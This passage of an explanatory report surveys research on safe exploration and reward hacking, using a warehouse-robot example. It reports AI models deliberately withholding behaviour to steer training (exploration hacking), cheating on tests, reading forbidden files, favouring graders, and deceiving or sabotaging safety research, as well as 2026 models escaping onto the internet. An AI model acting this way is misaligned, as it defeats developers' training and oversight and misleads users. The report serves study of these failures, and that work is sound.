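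Another approach is to build a robot that survives its mistakes. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.2 kg four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in about an hour, without first practising in a simulator. One of the paper's two algorithms chose an action every half second and drew it at random 25.5% of the time, or about once every two seconds. In each of five 80-minute trials, the robot ended up walking at 2 to 4 cm per second.

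Lupu and colleagues gave the robot oversized motors and joints that can't drive its legs into each other, so that random movements would not wreck it. It still wore holes in its feet, and a leg broke during one trial. In this work, safe exploration means protecting the hardware, which does not always protect people. For example, bigger motors on a warehouse robot would protect its gears but not the workers nearby.

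Developers can also let a robot make its worst mistakes in simulation. In *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots*, As, Tirumala and colleagues (2026) say that learning from scratch on a real system is likely to be highly unsafe and slow. In more than 100 training runs on a robot arm, a four-legged robot and a model race car, they trained policies in simulation and then continued training on the real machine. They found that simply switching from one to the other can go wrong because the software's estimates of how good each action is come from the simulator, and some are too high. Training favours the overrated actions, which lead the robot into situations where the estimates are even worse. Learning became stable when they kept the simulator's data and updated the policy less often than the estimates.

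*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that tries to keep within a cost budget in every training episode. It needs a cautious policy that is already safe. Before each new action, SOOPER adds up the cost so far in the episode, the expected cost of taking the action and then handing over to the cautious policy, and a penalty for how unfamiliar the situation is. If the total reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over.

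Suppose the warehouse robot's limit is 0.05 contacts per trip. In a familiar aisle, the expected number of contacts might be 0.02 and the penalty 0.01. The total of 0.03 is under the limit, so the robot may try a new way of passing people. In an aisle it has never seen, the penalty might be 0.06, which brings the total to 0.08, so the cautious policy takes over. But when the learner plans in its own model of the world, it gets a bonus for unfamiliar situations, so it keeps looking for new experience within the limit.

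Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a spot behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car learned to earn about twice the reward of the cautious policy and met its constraint throughout learning. Their proof covers an expected cost, so it doesn't guarantee that the car will never touch a tyre. It also assumes that the cautious policy is safe and that the learner's estimates of its own uncertainty are accurate.

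### Hubinger, Shah and Ray

At the end of 2019, soon after OpenAI released Safety Gym, the AI risk researcher Evan Hubinger published a post about safe exploration. It was mostly about models that learn how to explore, instead of following a rule such as ε-greedy. Such a model would look for information that helps it achieve its current goal, but not for information that would show the goal to be wrong.

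The robot that learned to bring solvent to table 4 when the staff meant the cabinet is a case of goal misgeneralization. After the warehouse changes its layout, a robot that explores well finds table 4 sooner, but it has no reason to try the cabinet to see which one the staff prefer. Hubinger called the first kind of exploration capability exploration and the second objective exploration, and worried that a model might become good at capability exploration without doing any objective exploration.

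Rohin Shah replied that "safe exploration" already had a meaning in machine learning, which was that the agent doesn't make a mistake, even by accident. Hubinger had written that ε-greedy is fairly easy to make safe, because its choices are random and engineers only have to provide an environment that is safe on average. ε-greedy isn't safe in Shah's sense, since a random action can lead the agent into a trap. Shah took Hubinger to mean that an exploring agent isn't trying to deceive or hurt people. He thought this was almost unrelated to avoiding accidents and that the two problems should have different names.

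Shah also thought that the post mixed two kinds of exploration.

| | Across episodes | Within an episode |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out, over many training runs, which behaviour earns reward | To find out which situation the agent is in now |
| What does the exploring | Usually a rule that people wrote, such as ε-greedy | The policy itself |
| On the warehouse robot | Trying both aisles over thousands of trips | Braking gently at the start of a trip to test whether the floor is wet |

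Exploration within an episode is close to Feldbaum's dual control, since the agent investigates to act better later in the episode. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2. Its developers varied the strength of a monster called Roshan during training, so the system learned to check how strong it was in the current game.

Hubinger accepted the distinction and explained in a second post, published early in 2020, why the two kinds of exploration behave differently in training. Ordinary training encourages testing the floor because it raises the reward for the same trip. Trying the slower aisle lowers the reward for that trip and only helps later ones, so developers have to add an incentive for it, and that incentive can cause harm. Hubinger therefore proposed defining safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes.

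The post also criticized the definition based on accidental mistakes because it doesn't specify by what standard a mistake is accidental. If an accident is anything the engineers didn't intend, the term covers most of AI safety. If it is anything the model didn't intend, avoiding accidents just means being competent. If it is anything the training objective would score badly, every failure in new conditions is an accident.

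Shah answered that the point was about existing usage, and that "we should really not be having terminology collisions with ML". Shah agreed that the machine learning definition makes little sense for very powerful systems, because it takes the view of an engineer outside the system. But it works well for a self-driving car that must learn without a single collision, since engineers know what a collision is and can use that knowledge to guide training. Safety Gym supports Shah here. Its designers decide what counts as an accident by listing in advance the unsafe events that the cost signal tracks, although the uncounted vase shows that they can leave some out.

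Alex Ray, the first author of the Safety Gym paper, joined the discussion and was not strongly attached to any particular wording. Ray predicted that the boundaries between episodes would probably become obsolete, since people learn without them. The two kinds of exploration would then merge, and "safe exploration" could cover both. Ray also doubted that there is a sharp line between accidents and everything else, because a robot should avoid wearing out its joints as well as crashing. Ray mentioned the joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times.

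Shah asked for a case that would count as improving exploration across episodes but not as preventing accidental mistakes, or the reverse. Hubinger couldn't offer one because "accidental mistake" didn't seem to have a clear enough meaning. Two cases from the warehouse example might qualify. A rule that sends the robot down promising aisles more often, instead of random ones, improves exploration across episodes but may not prevent any accidents. A robot that clips a shelf after it has finished learning makes an accidental mistake without exploring.

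Ray's prediction about episodes has only partly come true so far. The Open Ant learns continuously as it walks back and forth, without resets between episodes. Wendl et al. and As et al. still divide learning into episodes and leave learning without resets to future work. The word "episode" is also ambiguous. In the report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that people would naturally call an episode, such as one delivery, from the "incentivized episode", the period over which training pushes a model to earn reward. If training also credits a delivery with the rewards of the next ten deliveries, the incentivized episode is longer than one delivery, and testing the floor to benefit later trips becomes exploration within an episode.

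Hubinger's original worry also remains. Shah thought that an agent uncertain about its objective would naturally investigate it. Hubinger agreed but saw no clear way to build such an agent or to check that one had been built. A more recent post, *Shaping the exploration of the motivation space matters*, similarly distinguishes between language models exploring different actions and exploring different motives for acting. The warehouse robot's model might fetch a crate because a worker needs it or because fetching it scores well. Either motive earns the same reward, so the reward doesn't determine which one training strengthens.

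### Exploration hacking

Hubinger's first post came close to a problem that AI risk researchers now call exploration hacking. Jang and colleagues define it as an agent strategically altering its exploration during reinforcement learning to influence the outcome of the training. In training with ε-greedy, a separate rule decides when the robot does something random, and the policy can't override it. With a language model, the variety comes from the model's own probabilities, so training can't reward a behaviour the model never produces.

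They distinguish exploration hacking from reward hacking, which means getting high reward in an undesired way and need not be intentional. A model that is exploration hacking usually gives up reward on purpose. They also distinguish it from sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test, because the purpose of exploration hacking is to influence what the model learns.

Jang and colleagues' formal definition requires that the model almost never produces the behaviour the developers want on some part of the training tasks, even though it is capable of that behaviour. Evidence of the capability could be that the model produces the behaviour when the request is worded differently, or after a small change to the model's internal numbers. Unlike the verbal definition, the formal one doesn't require a strategy, so a model that merely stumbles over certain wordings could meet both conditions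 without trying to influence anything. They call their tests of capability possible heuristics and invite improvements.

Researchers found that language models deliberately trained to hold back on chosen tasks could resist later reinforcement learning meant to bring out those abilities. They also found that some current models that were not trained to hold back still reason about doing so when they have enough information about their training.

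Exploration hacking and unsafe exploration can occur separately. Suppose the developer uses reinforcement learning to teach the warehouse robot to take glass crates from a high shelf. The language model that plans its movements can already do this, but during training it deliberately proposes only plans that leave the crates where they are. The robot drops nothing and touches nobody, so its cost rate is zero and a safe RL researcher would report perfectly safe exploration. The low return isn't enough to identify exploration hacking either, because Doggo also scored close to nothing under a cost budget, which Ray and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of learning to walk safely.

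In the opposite case, a robot learns to reach the high shelf with the 5% random rule and nothing to check its movements. It breaks crates and bruises a packer's arm. Its random draws follow no strategy, and its policy doesn't influence when they happen, so its exploration is unsafe but involves no exploration hacking.

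## Reward hacking

Reward hacking means collecting a lot of reward without doing the job, unlike exploration hacking, which usually lowers a model's reward. Suppose the warehouse robot earns one point each time it scans a parcel. The developer expects it to scan each parcel once, on arrival at a packing table, so a robot that delivers 60 parcels an hour should earn 60 points. During training, the robot learns to hold a single parcel under its scanner and read the label every six seconds, which earns it 600 points an hour without delivering anything.

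A control theorist would consider the robot safe because it never leaves its safe set. Robotics and safe RL researchers would blame the reward, rewrite it and retrain the robot. A safety engineer would look for the missing requirement, since no one specified that a second scan of the same parcel shouldn't count. An AI risk researcher would also want the reward fixed, but would ask what else the robot learned while it was being rewarded for repeat scans.

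### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. David Krueger, who has since written about the muddle over "alignment", is one of them. They compare two reward functions, such as the proxy reward that a developer trains on and the true reward that the developer cares about. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

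J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. So some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If each delivery is worth one point of true reward, then switching from delivering to rescanning raises the robot's proxy return from 60 to 600 an hour and lowers its true return from 60 to 0. The pair is hackable.

The developer could repair the reward by counting only a parcel's first scan at the table. But suppose the staff also want the robot to clear the aisles, and value an hour of clearing as much as 30 deliveries. The repaired proxy gives no reward for clearing.

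| Policy | Proxy return per hour | True return per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver parcels | 60 | 60 |
| Clear the aisles | 0 | 30 |
| Stand still | 0 | 0 |

Among these three policies, no switch raises one return and lowers the other, so the pair is unhackable. Adding a policy that delivers in a random quarter of its hours and stands still in the rest makes the pair hackable again. This policy averages 15 by both measures, so switching to it from clearing the aisles raises the proxy return from 0 to 15 and lowers the true return from 30 to 15.

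Skalse and colleagues proved that proxy rewards are normally hackable. Suppose one policy is best by both the true reward and the proxy, another is worst by both, and the two can be mixed at random in any proportion. Any other policy ties with some mixture on true reward and with some mixture on the proxy. For example, clearing the aisles ties on true reward with delivering in half of all hours, and on the proxy with never delivering. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture between them beats the policy by one measure and loses by the other. The pair of rewards is therefore unhackable only if both put all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same score. A longer proof covers policies that respond only to the current state. The problem remains even among only policies close to the best, or only policies with very little randomness. For a finite list of policies, however,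 a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The theorem concerns what could happen, so it counts any disagreement between the two rewards, including over policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't matter if a dishwashing robot's proxy reward would give a low score to solving climate change, and that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They still recommend that developers check any policy trained on an approximate reward before using it.

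### Worse than the old policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider that definition too restrictive, because hardly any realistic proxy meets it. They start from a base policy, the behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the proxy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

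To apply this to the original scanning reward, divide the hour into 600 steps of six seconds. Suppose the warehouse's old, hand-written program delivers 60 parcels an hour and has to repeat six scans because of smudged labels. Then 10% of its steps earn a true point and 11% earn a proxy point, and the correlation is

r = (0.1 − 0.11 × 0.1) / √(0.11 × 0.89 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.95

Scanning is therefore an excellent proxy as long as the robot behaves like the old program. The rescanning robot delivers no parcels, while the base policy delivers 60, so its behavior is reward hacking by this definition too.

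The definition also suggests a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for behaving unlike the base policy:

proxy return − σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

Here σ is the spread of the proxy reward under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the two policies' mixtures of steps differ. The rescanning robot spends all its time on something the old program did in 1% of steps, so χ² = 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The penalty is about 0.99 points per step, which cuts the robot's 600 points an hour to about six. The old program incurs no penalty and keeps its 66, so training with the penalty no longer favours rescanning.

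Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the true reward falls as commuting time rises, and the proxy is average speed. Self-driving cars trained on the proxy alone blocked the highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. In the chatbot task, a small learned model of human preferences served as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the true return on each task, where higher is better.

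| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The last column shows whichever of several penalty strengths did best on the true reward. A developer who can't measure the true reward might choose a worse strength.

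A robot that learns to drive faster, delivers 65 parcels an hour and uses the remaining time for 50 pointless scans is not reward hacking under this definition, because 65 is more than 60. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the 2022 one. Skalse and colleagues classify a pair of rewards before anyone trains a robot, while Laidlaw and colleagues can also classify a particular robot after training.

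### Neighbouring terms

Researchers use several other terms for failures that resemble the scanning trick.

| Term | What goes wrong | On the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Extra rewards meant as hints change which behaviour scores best | It shuttles to and fro to collect points for approaching the table |
| Specification gaming | The behaviour fits the task as stated but not as intended | Told to empty a shelf, it tips the parcels onto the floor |
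| Simulator exploitation | The policy relies on something the simulator gets wrong | It throws parcels, because simulated parcels never break |
| Reward tampering | The system corrupts the process that produces the reward | It edits the scan count in the warehouse database |
| Overoptimization of a reward model | Training goes beyond the range where a learned score tracks human judgement | Its written delivery reports score higher and higher and make less and less sense |
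| Task gaming | A model cheats on a task that somebody set in its instructions | It ticks off parcels that it hasn't moved |
| Goal misgeneralization | The reward was right but the system learned another goal | It takes solvent to table 4 after the cabinet has moved |

These terms have no firm boundaries. DeepMind (2020) uses "task specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward, so some simulator exploitation also counts as specification gaming. Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking. Others reserve "reward gaming" for cases without tampering. Skalse and colleagues find this distinction imprecise because a reward could in principle penalise tampering whenever the recorded state shows its effects.

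In 2018 researchers found that a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture, because some hospitals had more cases, and that it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this reward hacking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions it alongside the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, the standard example of goal misgeneralization. By the definitions in the table, goal misgeneralization fits better, since the answers the system was trained on were not the problem.

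### Hints and crashes

Developers shape rewards because the real reward may come too rarely for a robot to learn from. Suppose the warehouse developer adds 0.1 points for every metre that the robot moves closer to the table. A delivery takes a minute and includes 20 m of driving towards the table, so it now earns 3 points, or 180 an hour. A robot that just drives back and forth beside the table at 1.5 m/s earns 270 an hour.

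In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that hints of a certain form never change which policy is best. The developer gives each state a number Φ, its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward whenever the robot moves from state s to state s′. If γ = 1 and Φ is −0.1 times the distance to the table, the robot loses 0.1 points for each metre it moves away. Shuttling then earns nothing, and a round trip earns only the point for the delivery. Researchers call such shaping "safe", meaning that it won't harm learning, not that it prevents injuries. Such shaping can't repair the scanning reward, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and that policy includes rescanning.

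Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 publications that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021). They were confident that 13 included reward shaping. One paper, for instance, penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. They wrote to the researchers behind ten of the papers and could calculate scores for nine.

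The first test compared a car that stays parked with one that crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. A second calculation gave the crash rate above which each function scored staying parked higher than driving. Even for the strictest function, that rate was about 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

The warehouse robot's earlier driving reward does poorly on the same test. Under that reward, a 40-second trip scores 6 without contact and −94 with it, and standing still scores −4. If q is the probability of contact, driving beats standing still on average whenever 6 − 100q > −4, which holds for any q below 10%. At 500 trips a day, driving would still score higher even if the robot hit nearly 50 people a day.

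Knox and colleagues judged nine reward functions on paper, one of them from a racing game. They found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving behaviour. They suspect this is because designers adjust rewards by trial and error until the car behaves well, as all eight groups that described their process had done. A reward tuned this way may still fail where nobody has tested it.

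### A simulator that had never seen a fall

Simulator exploitation can occur even when the reward is correct, because the simulator is inaccurate. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes how this happens in simulators learned from recorded data. Reinforcement learning finds small errors in the simulated physics and exploits them to reach an artificially high score, and the policy then fails on the real robot.

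A clear recent case of reward hacking involves ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) rebuilt learned simulators of the robot from 10,000 rows of recorded walking. The simulators predicted other recordings accurately, but the recordings contained no falls, so the network meant to predict falls had no examples to learn from. When walking policies were trained in these simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. In physics, outside the learned simulators, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Their imagined movements and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the original developers' policy.

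*All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a paper on a robotic fish, makes a similar point and describes anything a simulator can't penalise as "free reward". The team limited the fish to a few adjustable features of its swimming stroke so that it would stay where the simulator was reliable. But they never ran an unrestricted policy on the fish, so their experiments don't show that the restriction made the difference.

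Both formal definitions of reward hacking compare two rewards in a single world, so neither quite covers the falling robot, which has the same reward in simulation and in reality. The practical danger is the same, however. The 2025 survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* warns that policies that exploit modelling errors can endanger the robot and people nearby.

### Language models that look for the answer

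*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes systems that exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the set-up instead of solving the problem. The models showed awareness that users didn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked. In one of METR's tests, whose figures Rogero reproduces, the model cheated in 80% of attempts with the original instructions, 80% after "Please do not cheat", and 95% after a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

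*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online post, classifies everything in METR's article as task gaming. METR was testing finished models, so there was no training reward to hack. The difference affects the remedy, because a developer can fix a faulty training reward but can't control the tasks that customers set.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of assignment. In one, an agent must use visual clues to work out where a photograph was taken, but the computer also holds a file with the coordinates. An agent that notices the file is counted as cheating only if it reads it. Averaged over the ten categories, cheating scores for nine agents ranged from 11.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 scored zero in five categories and 62% in mathematical research, where the forbidden step was opening an archive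 with a claimed proof. Reminders such as "Don't cheat!" could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it. On matched tasks, the older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did and cheated less often after finding them.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 difficult programming tasks from real software projects, with three runs per task, after deleting every trace of the solution and blocking the internet. Nearly every model searched for the solution anyway, mostly on the hardest tasks and usually after an honest attempt had stalled. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only recorded search was on a task where inspecting the installed software was part of the work. Gui believes the others learned to search for solutions in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but he observed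 only the finished models, not their training.

Such numbers depend on the set-up. Phan and colleagues changed one sentence of the instructions in a chess task, asking the agent to show its ability against "other players" instead of the best chess programs, and cheating fell sharply. When they ran the model Muse Spark 1.3 with general-purpose software instead of its maker's own, its cheating rate rose from 41.6% to 96.6%. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that researchers often rely on another language model to judge from the records what was cheating.

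Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is less visible than cheating. In one of their examples, a model is asked for a random odd number, but a stray note in its input reveals that the grader rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

One study measured reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on invented documents. For one copy, the documents implied that graders reward a certain coding style and that the user, or the company's leadership, prefers the alternative. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the gap between how often the two copies use the style. Across versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at successive stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the gap in the grader's favor grew. When the conflict was between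 two authorities other than the grader, the gap stayed near zero. In a version of the model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, the gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model.

Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without any reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave perfectly while it predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour, so its good test results are hard to interpret.

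### Engineering bug or warning sign

Knox and colleagues object to the terms "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" because the terms unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimising a flawed measure. On this view, the designer made the error, and the remedy is a better measure. *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, says Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, described the problem in 1960 and accuses METR of presenting it as new. Gui's explanation also supports the engineering view, because a leaky training environment is a fixable bug. According to Rogero, researchers generally agree that making environments harder to exploit reduces reward hacking.

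People who see reward hacking as a warning sign accept most of this. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), a blog post, says it appears to be the first "potentially seriously dangerous class of misalignment" that people have seen. The argument also depends on three premises: that models can tell users don't want the trick, that a model rewarded for cheating learns to misbehave in other ways, and that the problem gets worse as models improve.

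METR's observations support the first premise, and so does a CheatBench case in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's protein designs and then opened the file in its next step. The case rules out simple ignorance of what the user wanted, but it doesn't establish that the model had a lasting goal of its own. No comparable evidence exists for the scanning robot, whose policy contains nothing about what the staff intended.

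The main evidence for the second premise is Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. As Rogero summarises it, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Inoculation prompting worked better. In this method, developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that it isn't disobeying anyone when it reward hacks.

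If reward hacking is only a bug in the reward, it is hard to explain why inoculation prompting works. The loophole and the points for using it are the same whether or not the model has permission to use it, yet the wider misbehaviour differs. What a model learns from a faulty reward therefore seems to depend on whether it was breaking a rule. But Rogero reports that the method has gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works.

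Two experiments from November 2026 suggest that some cheating depends on the immediate situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) showed agents a cheat that had been accepted and then gave them a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure was 39%. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identified a pattern of activity inside language models that grows stronger as a task goes badly. In Qwen3.6-27B, it rose over the ten turns before a cheat and dropped soon after. Artificially strengthening the pattern increased cheating, and weakening it reduced cheating. Neither experiment trained a model on rewards for cheating, so they don't contradict Anthropic's study.

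The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Rogero cites three comparisons. More capable models generally cheated more in two of them, except for OpenAI's models in one and Anthropic's in the other, and cheated less in the third. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark, while a related model trained with more reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%. This suggests a link between exploiting loopholes and the kind of training, but it is only one pair of models, and *EvalSafetyGap* draws no general conclusion about scale.

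There is better evidence that the consequences have grown. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were apparently trying to cheat on their tests broke out onto the internet and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In September, Anthropic published its own assessment of cybersecurity incidents and admitted that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It also reported that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. It responded by fixing or removing the training environments that encourage such behaviour and by expanding its alignment training, in effect treating reward hacking as both a bug and a warning sign.

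Gui's experiment shows why a developer might need to do both. Fixing an environment keeps a model from learning new ways to cheat in it, but his models kept searching for loopholes after he had removed them all. The warehouse robot's driving policy is the easier case, because the rescanning disappears if the developer rewards only first scans at the table and retrains the policy from the beginning. The language model that interprets instructions may have trained for months on a faulty score, and correcting the score afterwards doesn't show what the model has already learned. To find out, the developer would have to give it a difficult job with no loophole and see whether it looks for one.

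## Dismissals that turn on a word

People sometimes reject another community's work because they read one of its words in their own sense. This can look like a rejection made for reasons unrelated to vocabulary. One way to tell the two apart is to write the argument as premises and a conclusion, replace the disputed word with what the speaker means by it, and see whether the conclusion still follows.

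Suppose the warehouse manager argues that the robot is safe, so nobody needs to lock up the solvent. If "safe" means that the robot never gets too close to anyone, the conclusion plainly doesn't follow. If the manager instead argues that a lock costs more than it is worth, no definition of "safe" will settle the disagreement.

### Ladkin looks for harm

In November 2018 Robert Schaefer, a research engineer at MIT, posted *AI and safety* (Schaefer, 2018) to the System Safety mailing list, which safety engineers use. He pointed members to the website of the AI risk researcher Victoria Krakovna, which hosted a database of AI systems that had made undesirable choices when given a specification.

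Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University replied the next morning, quoting a list of AI safety topics sorted by how soon they would matter (Ladkin, 2018). The short-term topics included data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data) and undesirable bias. The mid-term topics included preventing side effects and keeping systems under control, and the long-term ones concerned aligning superintelligent systems with human values.

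1. Safety means avoiding harm to people or the environment and damage to things.
2. The list connects none of its topics to such harm.
3. All the topics affect how reliable a system is.
4. So AI safety researchers may really be talking about reliability, which people have been confusing with safety for three decades.

Ladkin put the conclusion as a question. The second premise is true of the quoted words, but they are a poor guide to the research. One of the pages Schaefer linked, *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, drew on Jon Gauthier's blog post *Conceptual issues in AI safety*. The list comes from that post, where Gauthier was sorting research by time horizon and wasn't trying to define safety. Harm appears elsewhere in the post, for example in a passage from Paul Christiano about a profit-seeking automated organisation that extorts and manipulates people.

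Gauthier also questioned the label. The post suggested calling the short-term topics "machine learning security" and argued that much safety research could just as well be called doing machine learning better or specifying the task better. Gauthier's main worry was that present work might stop being useful if the technology changed. For example, planners in 1890s New York had good reason to work on removing horse manure, but then cars replaced the horses.

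The third premise is true, since poisoned data does make a system less reliable. But a fault can both reduce reliability and hurt somebody, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Reliability can't be the whole subject either, because safety engineers define it as meeting a specification, and a specification can have gaps. Dariusz Walter (2018) made this point in the same thread, after looking through Krakovna's database and finding that none of the systems seemed to have broken an explicit rule. They were reliable, even ingenious, and the gaps were in the rules. Walter imagined a system that judges harm to people by a thermal sensor. It could behead somebody, keep the remains at the right temperature in a slow cooker and still meet its safety requirement.

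Ladkin's dismissal fails because it treats "AI safety", the name of a research field, as a claim that every topic in the field fits the engineering definition of safety. *What Is AI Safety?*, published seven years later, makes the field's connection to safety explicit by defining the field by its aim of preventing or reducing harm.

A second argument in the thread was mostly about engineering practice rather than words. Olwen Morgan thought that Ladkin was focusing on details and missing the larger problem, and that engineers first needed experience of what can go wrong with AI. Ladkin answered that IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, already provides a method. Engineers assess the risk of using a neural network in a particular part of a particular system. If the risk is unacceptable, they remove the network or reduce the risk in some other way.

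Ladkin's example was an MD-11 airliner that NASA and Boeing flew with neural-network controls. If the ordinary control surfaces failed, the system could carry out the pilot's commands by giving the engines different amounts of thrust. Ladkin thought networks that had finished learning might be acceptable for this, but not ones that kept learning in flight. Airworthiness rules require engineers to show that a control system's risk is about one in a billion, and nobody could show that for a network that was still changing.

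Morgan (2018) replied that all hazard analysis depends on identifying how a system can fail. AI is useful because it finds solutions that people don't, and for the same reason it may create dangers that nobody suspects. Morgan therefore wanted a database of AI systems behaving unexpectedly, including cases with no evident connection to dependability.

This disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on vocabulary. Ladkin's procedure works well when there is a definite system and somebody has the authority to leave the network out. It is less help with a language model that takes orders in a warehouse one day and drafts letters for a hospital the next, and it can't yet be applied to superintelligent systems because none exist. Morgan's database could alert engineers to hazards they would otherwise miss, but collecting cases, however many, would not show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

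### Thirty-four uses of "safe"

A reader on the AI risk side had similar trouble with a reinforcement learning paper by Elad Sarafian and others. In a post on the Alignment Forum, where many AI risk researchers discuss their work, the reader counted 34 uses of "safe" or "safety" in the paper and still had no clear sense of what the words meant.

*Safe Policy Learning from Observations* (Sarafian, 2018) is about learning from many agents, none of them expert. The goal is a policy that will, with high confidence, do better than those agents do on average. This is safety relative to a baseline policy, one of the senses of the word that safe RL researchers use.

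Such a guarantee is useful because a learner can misjudge actions that are rare in its data. Suppose the warehouse robot's records contain 98 trips by the main aisle, averaging 6 points, and two lucky trips by the back aisle, averaging 9. A learner that relies on these averages will always take the back aisle. If that route is really worth only 2 points, the average return falls from 5.92 to 2. Sarafian's method limits how fast the probability of a rarely tried action can change. If the learner can at most double that probability, for example, it takes the back aisle on 4% of trips and the average falls only to 5.84.

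The post reasoned differently:

1. "Safe" in this work means avoiding injury or death in factories, in offices, on the streets and in the air.
2. The work doesn't mention existential risk.
3. So it may be of value to people concerned with existential risk, but only incidentally, and it may make their problem look better covered than it is.

The first premise misdescribes the paper. The paper's introduction, in lines the post quotes, calls "safe policy learning" ambiguous and gives it two meanings, an absolute one, such as the worst case, and a relative one. The post took its definition from García and Fernández's survey of safe RL, which the introduction cites. But the paper tests its method on a simple simulated taxi and four Atari games, where nobody can get hurt.

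The conclusion is still partly right after the misreading is corrected. A method for outscoring the average player of an Atari game isn't research on human extinction, and the worry about appearances becomes stronger if many papers with "safe" in the title aren't about injuries. The judgement that such work is useful only incidentally is more doubtful. Sarafian's learner stays close to the recorded behaviour because its estimates are unreliable elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a penalty against reward hacking based on much the same reasoning, except that the reward is unreliable rather than the estimates.

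The post's writer qualified the complaint, admitting to having forgotten that far more people work on everyday safety than on existential safety. The writer was surprised by how much of a bubble they had been in.

### Critch's one out of ten

Andrew Critch's 2020 post on research areas appears to contain a much harsher dismissal. Critch scored ten areas by how helpful further work in them would be to existential safety and by how neglected they were. He calls the scores "entirely subjective".

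| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1/10 | 3/10 | 1/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Agent foundations | 3/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 4/10 | 3/10 |
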